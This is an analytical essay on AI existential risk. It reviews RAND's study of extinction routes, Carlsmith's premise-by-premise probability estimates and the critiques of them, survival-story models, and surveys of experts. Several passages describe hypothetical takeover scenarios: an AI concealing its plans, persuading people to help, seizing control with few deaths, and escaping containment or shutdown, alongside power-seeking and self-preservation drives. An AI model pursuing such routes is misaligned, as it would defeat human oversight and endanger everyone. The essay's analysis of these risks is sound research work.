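Killing everyone might be difficult even for an AI system with that goal. In 2025, a three-person team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI system could do it, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, a scientist on the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

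An AI system probably could not cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Billions might die, but the survivors could rebuild.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. But the team thought someone could probably design a nearly 100% lethal combination of pathogens, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to find and kill separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that "we cannot rule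 out the possibility".

The third route was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Accelerating ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The report describes the use of these gases as a true extinction threat, but describes AI's role in it as unclear.

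The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The report also notes that a system could combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

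The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system might similarly take control with relatively few deaths, and could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

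This also weakens RAND's claim that extinction could not happen by accident. A system would have to conceal a geoengineering plot only while people could still stop it. After a takeover, the system could overheat the planet with its factories in plain view, even if it had no aim of killing anyone. RAND's last requirement would still matter, because a system that needed human workers to run its power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

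### Ethical objections

Thorstad notes that someone could accept the argument up to this point and still deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic. He mentions the view, citing Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, that creating people with good lives doesn't make the world better, and that people who are never born lose nothing.

The size of the loss depends greatly on whether future lives count. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time who each live for 80 years. That is 100 trillion future lives, or 12,500 for every person alive today. But even someone who gives those lives no weight must count the people who already exist, and on Greenblatt's estimate a takeover would kill about four billion of them. Someone can also value the continuation of humanity itself, as people value the survival of a language, without thinking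 that each additional happy life improves the world. The objection to counting future lives is the strongest reason not to call a takeover a catastrophe when people keep Earth but lose the rest of the galaxy, because the people alive at the time might lose very little.

A pessimist might welcome extinction because it would spare our descendants from suffering. Thorstad cites David Benatar for this concern. Most people think their own lives are worth living, though a pessimist may say they are deceiving themselves. The better answer is that takeover is a poor way to prevent suffering. It could leave people alive in terrible conditions, and Greenblatt mentions outcomes worse than death, such as a system mistreating people to carry out a threat against someone else. The systems in control might also create vast numbers of new minds that can suffer. Even if a pessimist is right about human lives,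 people can choose to have fewer children while they remain in control, but after losing it they can't stop an AI system from creating more misery.

The last objection is that our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are, so that replacing us would be an improvement. Many people who fear takeover accept part of this. *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a Mindplex review by a supporter of building superintelligence, quotes a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The footnote says that life from Earth, including superhuman AI minds, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", though Yudkowsky and Soares object to rushing into it.

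The objection also assumes that the successors would be worthy, and the earlier steps in the argument give no reason to expect that. A system that took over because its training went wrong would have gained power through its ability to win, whatever its values. It might have no experiences at all and spend the next billion years calculating digits of pi. Even if it created a wonderful civilisation, that wouldn't justify killing the people already here, just as an invading army couldn't justify a massacre by settling the land with happier people.

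Whether takeover would be a catastrophe is harder to judge if the AI systems have moral status and nobody dies. Bales suggests that once such systems exist in large numbers, they might justly have most of the influence over a shared civilisation. But this doesn't mean people should want that outcome while they are still deciding whether to create the systems. He adds that the answer may depend on what kind of civilisation the systems would build, and on whether morality requires using vast resources for good whenever possible. If morality does require this, leaving people one pleasant planet would do little to make up for wasting the rest of the galaxy.

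## How doubts about single links change the overall probability

Most critics reject some links of the argument and accept or ignore the others. The table gives the main doubts about each link.

| Link | Who doubts it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong goals | Thorstad, Amodei | Known training errors are too small, or models absorb humanlike motives |
| Shared subgoals | Thorstad, Sharadin, Gallow | The versions that hold are too weak to predict catastrophe |
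| A decision to take over | Barnett | Trade usually serves a system better than war |
| The advantage needed to succeed | Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor | Discoveries spread to rivals, and capability isn't the same as power |
| Failure of containment | Security experts such as Lee | AI agents need hardware that other people control |
| Catastrophe | Supporters of AI successors | A future run by AI might be better than ours |

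A critic who is certain that one link is false can ignore the rest. But most of these critics only think the link they dispute is unlikely, so the overall risk also depends on how likely the other links are.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a rough probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones do. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

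| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his most pessimistic figures for the argument's premises gave about 40%.

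Carlsmith's premises don't match the six links exactly. Someone who expects AI systems to prefer trade to war should lower the figure for power-seeking, while someone who expects rivals or off switches to stop these systems should lower the figure for disempowerment. Carlsmith's own doubts about disempowerment come largely from the gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power.

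Two people can agree on most of these figures and still reach very different totals. Suppose they disagree only about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. One puts both at 10%, and the other puts both at 80%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.65 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.3%

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 21%

They differ by a factor of 8 on each of the two premises, so their totals differ by a factor of 64.

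The estimate also changes as AI improves. Agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and companies compete to build better ones, so someone might treat the first two premises as certain. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, the risk is then

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

This is almost double his original estimate, without any new evidence that alignment is hard. But the evidence since 2021 should change the other four figures too.

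### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and the table shows some of their answers. The last column is the product of each reviewer's probabilities for the final four premises, which is the risk their answers imply if the first two are true.

| | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall by 2070 | If the first two premises are true |
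|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Wallace | 30% | 75% | 2% | 21% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% | 63% |

A low overall estimate can reflect doubt about dates rather than doubt about the argument. The philosopher David Wallace's overall estimate is lower than Carlsmith's because he gave the necessary systems only a 10% chance of becoming possible by 2070. If they do become possible by then, his other answers imply a 21% risk, about twice Carlsmith's. The 21% is the chance of disempowerment, since he gave no estimate for the final premise.

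Ben Garfinkel, whose earlier work on AI risk arguments helped inspire Carlsmith's report, considered alignment difficulty their most important disagreement. His answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions* point out that some failures are much less natural than others. A manufacturer could easily make trousers that explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible one would do so by accident. Planes, however, crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Garfinkel thinks it is an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers.

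Carlsmith replied that many people worry because they think power-seeking is a natural failure for any system that plans. If instrumental convergence is false, he wrote, "things are really looking up". Doubts about the second link can therefore lower the probabilities assigned to both alignment difficulty and power-seeking.

Garfinkel also found it hard to judge power-seeking and disempowerment separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a wasteful policy, and some of these would require a much more frightening system than others. He would have preferred to skip the premise about trillion-dollar damage and estimate the chance of disempowerment directly.

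In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". He assigned 85% to the premise that advanced AI will be possible, 95% to a premise similar to alignment difficulty, and 95% to catastrophe if both hold, which multiply to about 77%. He expected society to respond so badly that people would probably fail even if alignment weren't especially hard.

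In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three, including 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their median overall probability was 1%. Carlsmith moved his own estimates only somewhat towards theirs, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on such long-range questions.

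Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure. The median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians, so we can't work out a group's view of the whole argument by multiplying its median answers. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that any forecaster made a mistake.

### Why multiplying can mislead

Anyone estimating the probability of a premise has to assume that the earlier premises are true, which is difficult to do properly because the premises share causes. Suppose developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. Careless developers have an 80% chance of making each of three mistakes: giving a system badly wrong goals, missing the warning signs and failing to shut it down. Careful developers have a 10% chance of making each one.

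Taken separately, each mistake has a 45% chance of happening. Multiplying those figures suggests that all three will happen with probability

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 9%

But the correct figure is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

The difference arises because the first mistake is evidence that the developers are careless. If it happens, the chance of the second rises from 45% to 72%, and if both happen, the chance of the third is 79%.

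It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly has a reason to doubt that any system will gain a decisive advantage. Slow progress would also make containment easier. But the probability that containment fails is conditional on a system having already gained that advantage, so expecting slow progress shouldn't lower it nearly as much.

A long list of steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. Many people are reluctant to give any step a probability above about 80%, but ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kokotajlo had a similar worry when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and his overall figure of 65% is well above the 44% he would get by multiplying his own six answers.

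Carlsmith checked for this problem by rewriting his argument with three premises. He put possibility at 65%, alignment difficulty at 35% and everything after that at 20%, which again gives about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he tried to make the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises. A short list can mislead too, since one broad premise may combine several events that must all happen.

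Another difficulty is that a premise can come true in several ways. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith's catastrophe requires all six conditions, whereas Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Suppose hacking, persuasion and industrial growth each give an AI system a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one route works is

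1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If all three routes depend entirely on whether the system can act before people notice, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is still 20%. More routes therefore add much less risk if the same defence would block all of them.

The number of developers matters for the same reason. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought Carlsmith's premises encouraged readers to imagine a particular dangerous system instead of asking whether every developer would avoid building one. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Lifland put the overall risk at 30%.

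Carlsmith accepts that his method gives a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to build one. But 5% is a lower bound only if his probabilities for the six premises are right or too low. He also says he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that any one of the premises was false.

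### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four possibilities:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
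- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the four survival stories to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the next coin, and so on. AI destroys humanity only if all four land tails, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four stories' chances of failing, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed.

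| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each story's chance of failure differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues think strong optimism is unreasonable given the problems with each story. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

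The moderate optimist's 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's original 5%, but the two figures measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not a future in which AI systems hold political power while leaving people largely free in their personal lives.

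This method is also sensitive to the length of the list, but here a longer list lowers the estimated risk. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth survival story and gave it a 50% chance, the risk would fall to about 3%. Leonard Dung makes a similar point in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Anyone who overlooks a survival story, such as many misaligned systems holding one another back without human oversight, will overestimate the risk, and anyone who overlooks a way for AI to cause disaster will underestimate it. Dung therefore suggests using survival stories for an upper bound and arguments like Carlsmith's for a lower one. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

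Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth story about many competing systems. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but that is unlikely.

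The comparison is less convincing for AI than for parties. Most people have seen many friends miss parties and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence. Dung's bounds also depend on good estimates for the survival stories people do list. Someone who is much too confident in oversight can still underestimate the risk, even if they forget many other survival stories.

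In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects to the case against one story, alignment, arguing that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as countries with conflicting goals usually coexist. If this persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries keep the peace partly because each can hurt the others, and people might be unable to deter a much stronger AI system.

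### What AI experts believe

AI experts disagree as widely as Carlsmith's reviewers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Field also cites a survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned thousands of researchers who had published at a leading conference. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

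Field didn't ask for an overall probability. He asked 111 experts whether they agreed with statements about AI, several of which bear on particular links:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
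| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

The last two answers show how much the wording matters. Since 43% and 77% add up to more than 100%, some people must have agreed with both statements. They may think the risk is smaller than the public debate suggests but still large enough to deserve attention.

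Only 21% of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Yet about half expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. Some may have worked out for themselves that survival is useful for many goals, or they may have had a different reason. The word "spontaneously" in the statement could mean either that a system reasons its way to a subgoal or that it picks up a tendency in training.

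Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about it. Participants' views barely changed after they read short passages, including one by Stuart Russell on the dangers of misalignment.

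The sample was small and not very representative. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what AI experts in general believe.

Longer discussions don't necessarily lead people to agree either. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated the chances of various extinction events, and the two groups still disagreed significantly afterwards. Some of the disagreement may come from whom people talk to. Carlsmith admits that he most often discusses AI risk with his friends and colleagues, who are much more worried about it than most people, and he expects this to have distorted his judgement in ways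 he can't easily correct.
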